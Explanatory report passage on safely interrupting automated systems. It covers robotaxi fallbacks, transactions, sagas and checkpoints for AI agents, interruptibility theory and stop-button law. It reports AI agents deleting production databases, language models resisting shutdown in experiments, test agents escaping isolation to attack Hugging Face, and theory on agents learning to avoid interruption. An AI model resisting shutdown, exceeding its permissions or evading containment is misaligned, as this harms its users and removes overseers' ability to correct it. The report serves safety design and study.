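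San Francisco's emergency services reply that these records understate the problem, because staff were too busy to write reports. They are also more worried about larger fleets and larger disasters. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) describes how hundreds of robotaxis could freeze during an earthquake, flood or fire. The December outage also disrupted mobile networks, which the cars need to request help. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman says regulators should now require companies to prove they can handle an earthquake.

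The two positions are easier to reconcile if the rule depends on the situation. After a collision, someone may be under the car, so moving could be far worse than blocking a lane for a few minutes. At a dark traffic light, the car can follow a known rule and wait before the junction instead of in it. The harm from waiting there grows with time and the number of cars, so the car needs a way to clear the road even if no one answers its call for help.

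### Rules on fallback behaviour

ISO's standard sets minimum requirements and tests for the two simplest manoeuvres, a straight stop and a stop within the lane. It does not cover how the software decides that a manoeuvre is necessary, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible triggers. A car could therefore pass the tests and still stop too often or too late.

A California law, AB 1777, governs how robotaxi companies deal with emergency services, including instructions that keep cars away from an emergency scene. San Francisco has asked the state to also require emergency plans that match the size of each fleet, joint exercises with city agencies, and disclosure of where cars stop and for how long.

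China has drafted a mandatory national standard that addresses the apparent cause of the Wuhan stoppage. 凤凰网科技 reports that the draft, completed in June 2026, requires a car to handle the situation with its own systems when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails.

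## Software agents stopped mid-task: partial actions, rollback and safe interruption points

A software agent that stops halfway through a job can leave behind a half-filled database table or an unrecorded payment. These are much harder to notice than a robotaxi stopped in the wrong place, which a crew can tow away.

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, change databases or send messages. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) describes an agent's work as a repeated cycle of reasoning, tool use and feedback. A user, an error or a power cut can interrupt this cycle at any point. Stopping the model prevents further actions but does not reverse earlier ones. Whether the system is in a safe state therefore depends on the condition of the data and accounts the agent works on, not on whether the agent has stopped.

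### Moving a company's customer records

Suppose a company asks an agent to move the records of its 40,000 customers to a new database table. The agent copies the records, switches the company's application to the new table, deletes the old table, and emails every customer about the change.

| When the agent stops | What it leaves behind | Is it safe to stop here? |
|---|---|---|
| During the copying | An incomplete new table that nothing uses | Yes, if whoever continues knows that it is incomplete |
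| After the copying | Two full tables. The application still uses the old one, so the copy gradually goes out of date | Yes, but someone must update the copy before the switch |
| During the switch | Some of the application's servers write to the old table and others to the new one | No |
| After the switch | A working application, with the old table as a spare | Yes |
| After the deletion | A working application with no spare table | Only if someone has checked the new table |
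| During the emailing | Some customers have the email and others do not | Only with a reliable record of who has it |
| After the emailing | A finished job | Yes |

The best safe interruption point is just after the switch, because the application works and the company can still go back to the old table. That table becomes more out of date each day, though. If customers make 500 changes a day, going back after three days loses 1,500 changes unless someone first copies them to the old table.

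The company can also make the job safer to interrupt. If all the servers look up the table's name in one shared setting, the switch becomes a single action that can't be left half done. The agent could also send the emails first, then wait a week before deleting anything.

A stop command also has to arrive in time. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *I broke something* that a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that rate, a user who took 30 seconds to notice and react would lose about 14,000 files.

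### Transactions, logs and repeat-safe requests

Database engineers faced the problem of half-finished work long before AI agents existed, because computers crash. Their basic tool is the *transaction*, which Gray (1981) describes in *The Transaction Concept* as having three properties: atomicity (all of it happens or none of it does), durability (its effects survive failures) and consistency (it changes the data correctly). If a transfer takes £50 from one account and adds it to another, a transaction ensures that a crash between the two changes cannot make the money disappear.

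Databases commonly achieve this with a *write-ahead log*, a record on disk that they write before they change the data. Suppose a customer moves from Leeds to York:

1. The database logs the customer's number, the old value "Leeds" and the new value "York".
2. It changes the customer's record.
3. It logs that the transaction is complete.

After a crash, the database reads the log. It makes sure the record contains "York" if the final entry is there, and puts "Leeds" back if the entry is missing.

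Making the whole migration one transaction would not fully solve the problem, because a database can't take back emails that have already been sent. A transaction also usually locks the records it uses until it ends, so customers might be unable to change their details for hours. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) cites an analysis in which the frequency of deadlocks, where transactions wait for each other indefinitely, grows with the fourth power of a transaction's size, so a transaction ten times as large would cause 10,000 times as many.

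Outside the database, an agent may not know whether an action has happened. Suppose it asks an email service to send a message and the connection fails before the reply arrives. The service may or may not have sent it. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that an error message alone does not prove that nothing happened. If the agent tries again, the recipient may get two emails.

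Repeating a request is harmless if the operation is *idempotent*, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. "Set the customer's credit to £20" is idempotent, but "add £20 to the customer's credit" is not. A service can make other requests idempotent if the agent's software attaches a unique label, or request identity, to each one, such as "migration-notice-812". The service stores the label with the result, and when the same label arrives again, it returns the stored result instead of repeating the action.

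This works only if the service supports it. *Agent libOS* (2026) notes that a log on the agent's side cannot by itself prevent the service from acting twice. After a restart, a model may also write a slightly different request, which the service may treat as new. Ordinary software should therefore create and save the label before sending the request, so that the model does not have to reproduce it.

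### Sagas: an undo for every step

Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the *saga* for jobs too long to run as one transaction. A saga splits the job into a series of smaller transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, and pairs each one with a compensating action, C₁, C₂ and so on. The system then guarantees one of two sequences:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or, if the job has to stop after step *j*,

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

The last step needs no compensating action if the saga ends with it.

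A compensating action offsets a step's effect without necessarily restoring the earlier state. "Sagas" (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) gives the example of a step that reserves a seat on a flight. Suppose the step raises the number of reserved seats from 50 to 51, and another customer's reservation then raises it to 52. Resetting the count to 50 would erase the other customer's reservation, so the compensating action has to subtract one, which gives 51.

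| Step in the migration | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the records | Delete the new table | Nothing |
| Switch the application | Copy recent changes to the old table and switch back | A short interruption for customers |
| Delete the old table | Rebuild it from a backup | Changes made since the backup, unless the new table has them |
| Email the customers | Send a correction | Customers have already read the first email |

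Undoing the steps in reverse order matters because an agent that fails after the switch and deletes the new table first would delete the table the application is using.

A saga can also recover by going forward, using save-points that record how far the job has got. Suppose the system takes a save-point after the copying, completes the switch, and crashes while deleting the old table. It can cancel the unfinished deletion, reverse the switch and continue from the save-point. If it takes a save-point before every step, and every step succeeds when repeated often enough, it never needs to compensate. Once the agent has deleted the old table and emailed 15,000 customers, finishing the job is probably better than reversing it.

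One weakness of sagas is that other users can see their partial results. Another is that a compensating action can contain a bug, leaving the system unable to complete the job or undo it. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest writing an alternative version of the step or having a programmer repair it, which they admit is inelegant but practical.

Agents make sagas harder because they choose many of their steps as they go, so nobody can write all the compensating actions in advance. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that address this. SagaLLM generates compensating actions when it plans the job and runs them in reverse after a failure. STRATUS records completed actions, and a separate "undo agent" reverses them. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on the model to find both the compensating action and its inputs, and the model can get either wrong. A model that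 invents a table name while undoing a migration could delete the wrong table.

Jobs that involve several agents can also be harder to roll back, because an agent in another company may not have the instructions for undoing its step. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) proposes including the compensating action in the digital token that authorises the step, so that the agent receives both together. The paper calls this proposal "highly contestable".

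### Effects that nothing can compensate for

Some actions are difficult or impossible to undo. Garcia-Molina and Salem mention a transaction that fires a missile, and Jim Gray, in an interview with the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, gave the example of drilling a hole in a piece of metal. Letters and cheques are easier to correct, because the sender can post a second letter explaining the mistake or ask the bank to stop the payment.

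In the migration, no compensating action can restore a record after its only copy is deleted, or make a customer forget another customer's details after receiving them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that run for long periods, explains that effects in the outside world often cannot be literally undone because the agent does not own the systems it has changed. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey, or 6%, provide any rollback mechanism.

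One precaution is to classify actions before the agent starts. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) divides them into compensable, partially compensable and non-compensable, and requires explicit authorisation for the non-compensable ones. If the agent has already taken a non-compensable action, it should not claim to have reversed it. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* gives the example of a deposit that no compensating action can return, and argues that the system should then give the user a decision about what to do next.

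### A cancelled run and a deleted database

On the evening of 26 February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent worked through Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a *state file* listing the ones it manages. Grigorev's account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, explains how cancelling one command led to the loss of a different system:

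1. The state file was on Grigorev's old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the existing resources as missing and began to create them again.
2. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.
3. He asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets.
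4. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live resources of a separate course platform.
5. The agent then ran Terraform's "destroy" command, reasoning that this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one. Grigorev thought this logical and let it continue.

The command deleted the platform's network, servers and database, along with the automatic backups. The database held two and a half years of students' homework and projects.

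Grigorev upgraded to a faster support plan, which added about 10% to his cloud costs. Support staff found a backup that he could not see, and AWS restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows. Fortune (2026) also reported the loss and recovery.

Cancelling the first run was reasonable, and the duplicates it left did little harm by themselves. The clean-up, or compensating action, caused the damage because it used the wrong record of what to undo. In a saga, the software would have logged the identity of each new resource, and the clean-up would have deleted only those resources. The log would also have had to stay unchanged while the clean-up ran.

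Grigorev blamed himself for relying too much on the agent, which had advised him to keep the two projects separate. He now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. He also added deletion protection, moved the state file to shared storage and created backups that Terraform does not manage. Each night, an automatic process restores a backup and runs a simple query on the restored database to check that it works.

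Other losses may be harder to repair. An agent with access to a production server erased months of work on a finished TV season, according to *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware).

### Checkpoints and a world that does not roll back

Many agent systems save *checkpoints*, copies of their state that they can return to after a failure. Returning to one is called *rollback*. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 12 such systems, found three kinds of checkpoint, and tested five of the systems.

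| Kind of checkpoint | What it saves | What it usually leaves out | Systems tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | The conversation, results so far and steps still to do | Files and running programs | LangGraph, CrewAI |
| Workspace | The project's files | Running programs, installed software and files elsewhere | Hermes, Cline |
| Operating system or virtual machine | All the files and memory of an isolated computer | Information that the agent's software keeps elsewhere | E2B |

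None of these covers the outside world, such as payment services, mailboxes and remote databases. If an agent saves a checkpoint at time *t*₀ and rolls back at a later time *t*₁, it continues from the combination

(*S*(*t*₀), *ρ*, *W*(*t*₁))

where *S* is the state that the checkpoint covers, *ρ* is whatever state the uncovered parts of the system are in, and *W* is the outside world. These three may never have existed together before.

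Suppose an agent removes malicious code from a set of files, scans the cleaned files and records that they passed. Something then fails, and a rollback restores the files from a checkpoint taken before the clean-up but keeps the scan result. The checkpoint and the scan result are both accurate, but the result applies to the cleaned files, which the rollback has replaced. The agent may therefore release the malicious files as safe.

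Wu and colleagues describe five ways in which a correct rollback can go wrong.

| Failure | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing internal state | The checkpoint does not cover something the agent needs | The agent's notes record that a file passed a check, but a crash has replaced the file with an unchecked template |
| Inconsistent checkpoint | The saved parts come from different moments | Test results from after a repair accompany files from before it |
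| Outdated external state | The outside world has changed since the checkpoint | The agent sends confidential documents to an employee who has since left |
| Different replay | A repeated step gives a different result | A random selection of tests misses a defect that the first selection found |
| Forgotten external effect | Rollback erases the record of an action but not its effect | The agent requests a second access key and leaves the first one active and untracked |

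To measure how often these failures occur, the researchers ran 347 tasks from two benchmarks on each of the five systems, for a total of 1,735 executions. TerminalBench supplied 241 tasks, which included programming and system configuration, and AgentBench supplied 106, which involved operating systems, databases and a simulated household. In each execution, they rolled the agent back to a randomly chosen checkpoint and let it repeat the relevant steps. AI agents analysed the results, and the researchers checked them by hand, confirming 98.7% of the reported failures.

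The table gives the share of each system's 347 executions in which each failure occurred.

| System | Missing internal state | Inconsistent checkpoint | Outdated external state | Different replay | Forgotten external effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
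| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |
| All executions | 67% | 28% | 11% | 68% | 2% |

E2B saves files and memory together, so it had no missing or inconsistent internal state. Hermes and Cline often combined files from one moment with a conversation from another. Cline lets users restore the two separately, and Hermes undoes only the latest turn of the conversation when it restores files.

The researchers forced a rollback in every execution and counted a failure when it affected information that could change the task's outcome, so these percentages are not accident rates. A replay that differs from the original may turn out just as well. But the failures can matter, since all 30 attacks that the researchers built from a sample of them succeeded. The researchers warn against ranking the systems, because the systems save checkpoints at different times. E2B has no automatic schedule, so the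 researchers chose to save a checkpoint after every tool call.

The low figure for forgotten external effects is probably the least representative, because most benchmark tasks used local files or simulated environments and few sent anything to an outside service. An agent that pays invoices or emails customers has many more chances to repeat an action.

Wu and colleagues therefore tested 96 further tasks that made payments, sent messages or changed online resources. They caused a failure between each action and the checkpoint that recorded it. When the agent acted first and recorded afterwards, recovery went wrong in 90 cases, usually because the agent repeated the action. When it recorded first, recovery went wrong in 93, usually because it skipped an action that had never happened. Neither order prevents these errors, but the results do not show how often such failures would happen in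 practice, because the researchers caused every one deliberately. In the migration, a failure at this point sends some customers a second email if the agent acts first, and leaves some without any if it records first. Request identities would prevent the duplicates if the email service supported them.

Vague wording in an agent's saved state can also cause errors when the agent resumes. The researchers found 1,357 references in saved states whose meaning depended on the circumstances, including 222 uses of "now". If an agent saves the instruction "copy all records changed since yesterday" and resumes two days later, it will miss some of them, so it should save the actual date instead.

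### Which checkpoint to resume from

Most systems keep several checkpoints, and the newest is not always the best one to resume from. Suppose the migrating agent saves a checkpoint after someone approves the copied records. It then reformats the phone numbers, saves another checkpoint, and fails a check because some numbers have lost their first digit. If the agent crashes, resuming from the newest checkpoint restores the damaged numbers.

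In *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, Zhang and Liu (2026) propose that the system either choose a checkpoint supported by current evidence and an action allowed from there, or refuse to continue automatically. They tested the choice of checkpoint on 20 pairs of documents, each with an approved version and a newer one that lacked a required element, such as a heading or a citation. After an interruption, one policy restored the newest version and the other the newest approved version.

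The first policy chose an allowed starting point in none of the 20 cases, and the second did so in all 20. A model then repaired each document, and all 40 final files passed the check, so a reader could not tell from them which policy had started from a rejected version. The bad starting point did no harm here because a simple text search could confirm the repair. It would matter more in the migration, where a check might miss some of the damaged phone numbers.

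Resuming from any valid checkpoint saves work. When a task failed at its second, fourth or eighth step, restarting from the beginning took two, four or eight extra step attempts, while resuming from the last checkpoint took one.

Zhang and Liu also tested whether the system would refuse to continue when it should. They ran 18 cases twice each. In six cases, the evidence for a checkpoint was still valid and the agent was supposed to continue. In another six, the evidence had expired, and in the remaining six, an earlier action had an unknown outcome that made every way of continuing unsafe. The system made the right decision in all 36 runs, continuing in 12 and stopping in 24. This shows that it followed its rules, but someone still has to write those rules and decide how long an approval lasts.

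### Changing the plan while keeping useful work

Users often interrupt an agent because they want it to continue with a different plan. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) addresses how the servers that run the model can handle this case. In the paper's example, a coding agent has started to change a program's interface when the user asks it to leave the interface alone. The old plan's output must no longer have any effect, but the model has already read much of the program, and reading it again would waste time.

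A server stores the results of that reading in a *key-value cache*, which the model uses when it generates further text. RETIRE, the system that Zhang and colleagues built at the chip company NVIDIA, handles an interruption in five stages:

1. **Advance.** It revokes the old plan's authority, so the server rejects any of its output that is still waiting for delivery.
2. **Fence.** It stops the old computation at the next *safe point*, where the processor can avoid starting more work on the old plan, and prevents that computation from changing the cache.
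3. **Align.** It finds the part of the cache that the new plan can use and checks that it is complete.
4. **Resume.** It starts the new plan from there.
5. **Reclaim.** It frees the old plan's remaining memory while the new plan runs.

Revoking authority has to come first because an ordinary abort does not recall output already in a queue. In 18 trials, 170 tokens (short pieces of text) from abandoned plans still reached the recipient after the abort, while none did with RETIRE.

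Zhang and colleagues also measured the time from an interruption to the new plan's first output, in a test where the old and new plans shared 90% of their text. The median was 1,127 milliseconds with an abort and a fresh start, and 951 milliseconds with RETIRE. The median reduction across matched trials was 17.1%. Stopping the old work sooner reduced the time by 5.6% by itself, and reusing the cache reduced it by 10.3%.

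The difference was larger when interruptions came in bursts. One test replayed the timing of 24 recorded interruptions of coding agents within two minutes. With ordinary aborts, abandoned plans delivered 40,499 tokens and only three of the nine final plans produced any output. With RETIRE, abandoned plans delivered no tokens and all nine final plans produced output. In normal use, the extra checks slowed text generation by about 1%.

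RETIRE controls the model's output and memory but leaves external actions to the software that runs the agent. Suppose the user of the migrating agent asks it to keep the old table just as the model is writing the command to delete it. Revoking the old plan's authority can keep the command from reaching the database if it is still on the server, but once the database has deleted the table, the company will need a backup to restore it.

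## What a stop command should make an AI system do: theory, proposals and law

Suppose someone presses stop while an agent migrating customer records is halfway through switching the servers to a new database table. Stopping immediately would leave some servers using the old table and others using the new one. Letting the agent finish the switch would take another 20 seconds and keep the data consistent, but an agent allowed to finish one step before stopping might also go on to the next ten. Much of the theory deals with the more basic problem that a learning agent may learn to avoid being stopped.

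### Interruption as a change of policy

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns from numerical rewards. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes an imaginary warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. These interruptions reduce the average reward for outdoor work to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners consider the outdoor work more important. Such a robot might also learn to disable its stop button.

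Their remedy is to make the agent itself behave differently during an interruption, so that the interruption does not look like part of the task. The scheme has three parts:

- The *interruption signal*, *I*, is 1 if someone has sent a stop signal or a sensor has detected a danger, such as a cliff edge, and 0 otherwise.
- The *interruption policy* is the rule that chooses the agent's actions during an interruption.
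- The *probability of obeying*, θ, is the chance that the agent switches to that policy when the signal is on.

At each step, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ*I* and its ordinary policy the rest of the time.

An interruption therefore doesn't have to be a halt. The robot might stop moving, or first step back from the cliff. In the database example, the system could finish the switch and then stop. But the proofs hold for any interruption policy, including unsafe ones. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the interruption leads to a safer situation, so designers still have to work out which actions are safe.

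θ starts below 1 because an agent that always obeys in a certain place never finds out what its own actions would have achieved there. It rises towards 1 as the agent learns, and an agent that has finished learning can obey every time. One schedule that the proofs allow is θ = 1 − *c*/log *t* at step *t*, where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. With *c* = 1, the agent obeys 86% of the time at step 1,000 and 93% at step one million. A smaller *c* makes the agent obey more often but learn more slowly about the places where people interrupt it.

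### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

An agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite the interruptions, it eventually learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether it does so depends on how it estimates future rewards. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ in one term:

- Q-learning: reward now + γ × (value of the best next action)
- Sarsa: reward now + γ × (value of the action the agent actually takes next)

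The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Orseau and Armstrong give an example with γ = 0.5. One job pays 0.9 per step, and nobody interrupts it. The other pays 1 per step but takes the agent through a place where an interruption can force it into an action that pays nothing. Without interruptions, the second job is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and the first is worth 1.8. If interruptions occur half the time, the second job is worth at most

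1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75

Sarsa counts the forced actions as the agent's own, so the agent learns the lower value and chooses the first job, avoiding the place where people can interrupt it. Q-learning uses the best next action even when an interruption prevented it, so its estimate stays at 2. To correct Sarsa, it is enough to replace the forced action in the calculation with one drawn from the agent's ordinary policy.

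Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the same is possible for policy-search methods, the family that includes much of the reinforcement learning behind today's language models. They also pointed out that scheduled interruptions, such as an hour's pause at 2 a.m. every night, may need a completely different solution, because the agent should prepare for the pause. A safely interruptible agent acts as if nobody will stop it, so it has no reason to avoid starting a long database switch at 1:59.

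*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the scheme to multiple agents, each with its own signal, policy and probability of obeying. The problem is harder with several agents because interrupting one can change what the others learn. If staff often stop one robot at a junction, for example, the robots behind it may learn to take another route.

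Researchers have also studied whether a reward can make an agent accept a stop command. Suppose an agent loses 100 points for ignoring the command. If finishing the task earns 150, it still gains by ignoring the command, and a large enough task reward would outweigh a larger penalty too. An agent is fully *corrigible* if it accepts correction and shutdown without resisting or deceiving people. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward of this kind can make an agent fully corrigible in every environment of a broad class. The paper instead proposes separate rewards in a strict ranking, with safety above the task. The agent considers the task only when the safety rewards leave more than one option open.

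*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt machines, cites a similar proof by Alessio Benavoli and colleagues. Their solution also ranks the stop command above everything else, but it relies on the systems around the agent to reach a safe state once the agent has stopped, so even perfect obedience by the agent doesn't guarantee a safe stop.

### Pause, redirect, stop, reverse

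Recent proposals for language-model agents include more than an off switch. After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, researchers, AI companies and government institutes published ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under the principle of interruptibility, people must be able to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent must not be able to tamper with the controls. Interventions should escalate from slowing the agent down to pausing, isolating and finally terminating it. Whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs must also undo the agent's effects where necessary.

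*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* describes six types of intervention. The examples in the table apply them to the customer-record migration.

| Intervention | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Suspends the agent until a condition is met | Hold the copying while someone checks a sample |
| Escalate | Passes the decision to a person or a more authorised agent | Ask a manager before deleting the old table |
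| Narrow | Lets the agent continue with fewer permissions | Allow it to read the old table but not delete it |
| Modify | Rewrites an action before it takes effect | Remove customers' details from a message |
| Defer | Holds an action until something else has happened, with a deadline | Send no emails until the new table passes its checks |
| Rollback | Returns to a checkpoint and compensates for later actions | Copy recent changes back and return to the old table |

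The architecture can intervene at seven points in an agent's cycle of planning and acting. It can block an action until just before the action takes effect, after which only rollback can help. A prototype of the decision-making component took less than ten microseconds per decision, but the whole system has not yet been tested on a live agent benchmark.

An intervention that is mild for the agent can still harm the process. Pausing the agent halfway through the switch leaves the servers split between two tables, and slowing it down makes the split last longer. Taking away its permissions then could prevent it from repairing the split. The right intervention therefore depends on both what the agent has already changed and how badly it is behaving.

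*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers large networks of agents that hire each other. To stop one agent's work, overseers need a reliable record of the tasks it has passed to others. They also need a safe way to resume if the interruption proves unnecessary, as when restarting a plant after a spurious trip. The strongest automatic response it proposes pauses all "non-essential" activity across the network. Someone has to decide beforehand which activity is essential, because there may be no time during the emergency.

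Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, is stricter about obedience. The models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Neither requirement determines what happens to the half-finished changes the task leaves behind.

### What the law requires

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The provider must build in this ability, and the organisation that uses the system must assign the overseers.

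The Act does not settle what counts as a safe state, who may order a halt and on what evidence, or when the system may run again. Perez found similar gaps across 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and only those of the EU, South Korea and Vietnam provide a way to stop a system in operation. None fully specifies how to coordinate a halt, what to preserve or when to resume.

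California's SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of certain large models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of the model, its training and any versions under their control. Developers would have had to state in advance when they would do so, taking into account that a shutdown "could cause disruptions to critical infrastructure". The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026 but not passed, lists four measures, from cutting off access to shutting a system down. It would also require developers to preserve the model and its operating data. Neither bill specifies the order in which to apply its measures.

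Older safety law is more specific. When an American court halts a workplace operation because of an imminent danger, it must let the workers needed for the shutdown stay to carry it out "in a safe and orderly manner". After an accident in Quebec in July 2013, regulators also made rules on how to secure a train once it has stopped. An oil train parked on a slope at Nantes relied partly on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. Firefighters dealing with a fire in the locomotive shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air leaked away, and the train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where it derailed and killed 47 people.

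Resuming after a stop can also require conditions. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. The company could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages by 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter against the security bypass that had prompted the order. Perez notes that existing rules on stopping AI barely cover this kind of conditional return.

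### May an agent delay its own stop?

If stopping can do harm, an agent may have a good reason to delay. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, defines the problem relative to particular circumstances, because the desirable response to a shutdown request may vary with them. He adds that resisting shutdown is not clearly undesirable in every task. In the database example, an agent that stopped immediately would do more damage than one that took 20 seconds to finish.

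The objection to letting an agent delay a stop is that the stop then depends on the agent's judgement, and people often press stop because they no longer trust that judgement. A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley shows why an agent might delay without malice. Under his assumptions, an agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it has interfered with its stop button. It will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it expects a better outcome from staying on, and it will try to get the button pressed if it expects a better outcome from being off.

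Thorstad replies with the example of a dog that has picked up something disgusting. The dog would rather eat it, but drops it when asked. An agent could likewise prefer to finish its task as long as nobody objects, and prefer to stop once someone does. This design is coherent, but training has to produce that preference reliably.

Experiments on whether AI models allow themselves to be shut down have had mixed results. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three leading models of 2025 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow it reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad points out that Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance that remained after such instructions, and that a team at Google DeepMind eliminated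 the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. But Perez reports that most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions.

Stopping would have harmed nobody in this test, so the models had no safety reason to carry on. The result is a reason not to rely on instructions alone, but it does not show how well a model can tell a harmful moment to stop from a harmless one. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts shutdown requests at different points in existing benchmark tasks and recorded work with developers, so researchers can test this by comparing a model's response in the middle of a delicate step with its response afterwards.

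Agents can also obey too readily, so a system needs to check who sent a stop command. Perez describes a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's and told an agent to shut down. The agent did so, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights.

A fixed limit on how long an agent may take to stop can keep most of the benefit of a delay while removing most of the danger. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 of 1,000 stop commands arrive when an immediate halt would cost £2,000 each time, and that one arrives while the agent is doing £10,000 of damage a minute. Letting the agent decide when to stop could save £100,000, but carrying on for ten minutes in the last case would cancel the whole saving. If nothing can extend the delay beyond one minute, the loss in that case is at most £10,000.

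### A stopping sequence the agent cannot veto

Engineers can provide that time without giving the agent a choice. They can fix the stopping sequence in advance and have a separate protective layer carry it out, as on a gas platform. The safety standard for electrical equipment on machines already distinguishes cutting power immediately from bringing the machine to a controlled stop and then cutting power. The controlled stop takes longer but still doesn't depend on a decision by the machine.

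The same division is possible for AI agents because a language model cannot act by itself. As Perez explains, the model only produces a request, and an ordinary program with the necessary passwords carries it out. Whoever controls that program can block the request, whatever the model writes. For the migration, the protective layer could work as follows:

1. It rejects all new requests from the model.
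2. It checks whether the switch is complete. If not, it runs a prepared script that completes or reverses it.
3. It stops the emails and records which customers have received one.
4. It revokes the agent's passwords, saves the logs and alerts a person.

If the second step takes more than a minute, the layer makes the application read-only, so customers can see their details but not change them, and then goes to the next step. The company can test the whole sequence by stopping trial migrations at different points.

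The order of shutdown steps matters because an agent runs in several places at once. If the model stops producing output, other software may still carry out its earlier instructions. If someone cuts off one tool, the agent may try another. Cutting the power stops the local equipment but can destroy the logs that people need afterwards.

The layer can also fail, and the repair may then be blocked. The design in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* blocks an action unless every relevant control approves it. This is a sensible default for new actions, but if a control breaks down during the switch, the design could also block the repair, much as the closed valves at Fukushima blocked cooling. The prepared script therefore needs its own permissions and a way to run that does not depend on the failed control.

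This approach works for the migration because people know its steps. Suppose instead that a manufacturer asks an agent to cut its supply costs. The agent cancels a contract and is negotiating a replacement when someone presses stop. If the layer blocks everything, the factory may run out of parts. If it lets the agent sign the new contract first, the agent has delayed the stop. No one wrote a script for this situation, because no one knew the agent would cancel the contract.

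The agent could write a stopping plan before each important step, but the layer would depend on the model's own account of what is safe. A person could approve each plan, though someone approving hundreds will probably stop reading them carefully. A second AI model could judge the plans faster, but it would need to assess the situation about as well as the first, and two similar models may make the same mistake.

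An agent may also be able to get around the layer. In July 2026, OpenAI tested about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents communicated through a shared store of software that they were meant to read but not change, and reached the open internet. About 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

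For open-ended work, the safest remedy is to restrict what the agent may do so that it is never in a state where it cannot stop. The purchasing agent could be allowed to cancel a contract only after signing a replacement. The manufacturer might then pay two suppliers for a while, and it would miss some savings. Thorstad warns that technical solutions to the shutdown problem can greatly reduce an agent's performance, and these restrictions have a similar effect.

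Restricting an agent is not enough if its work has to continue. Perez imagines an agent that allocates electricity and diverts it from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Stopping the agent does not restart the plants. Restoring them takes days, and people have no other source of water in the meantime. Perez therefore calls for fallbacks that do not depend on AI. In such a system, the stop command has to transfer the essential work to a person or a simpler controller before it shuts the agent down.
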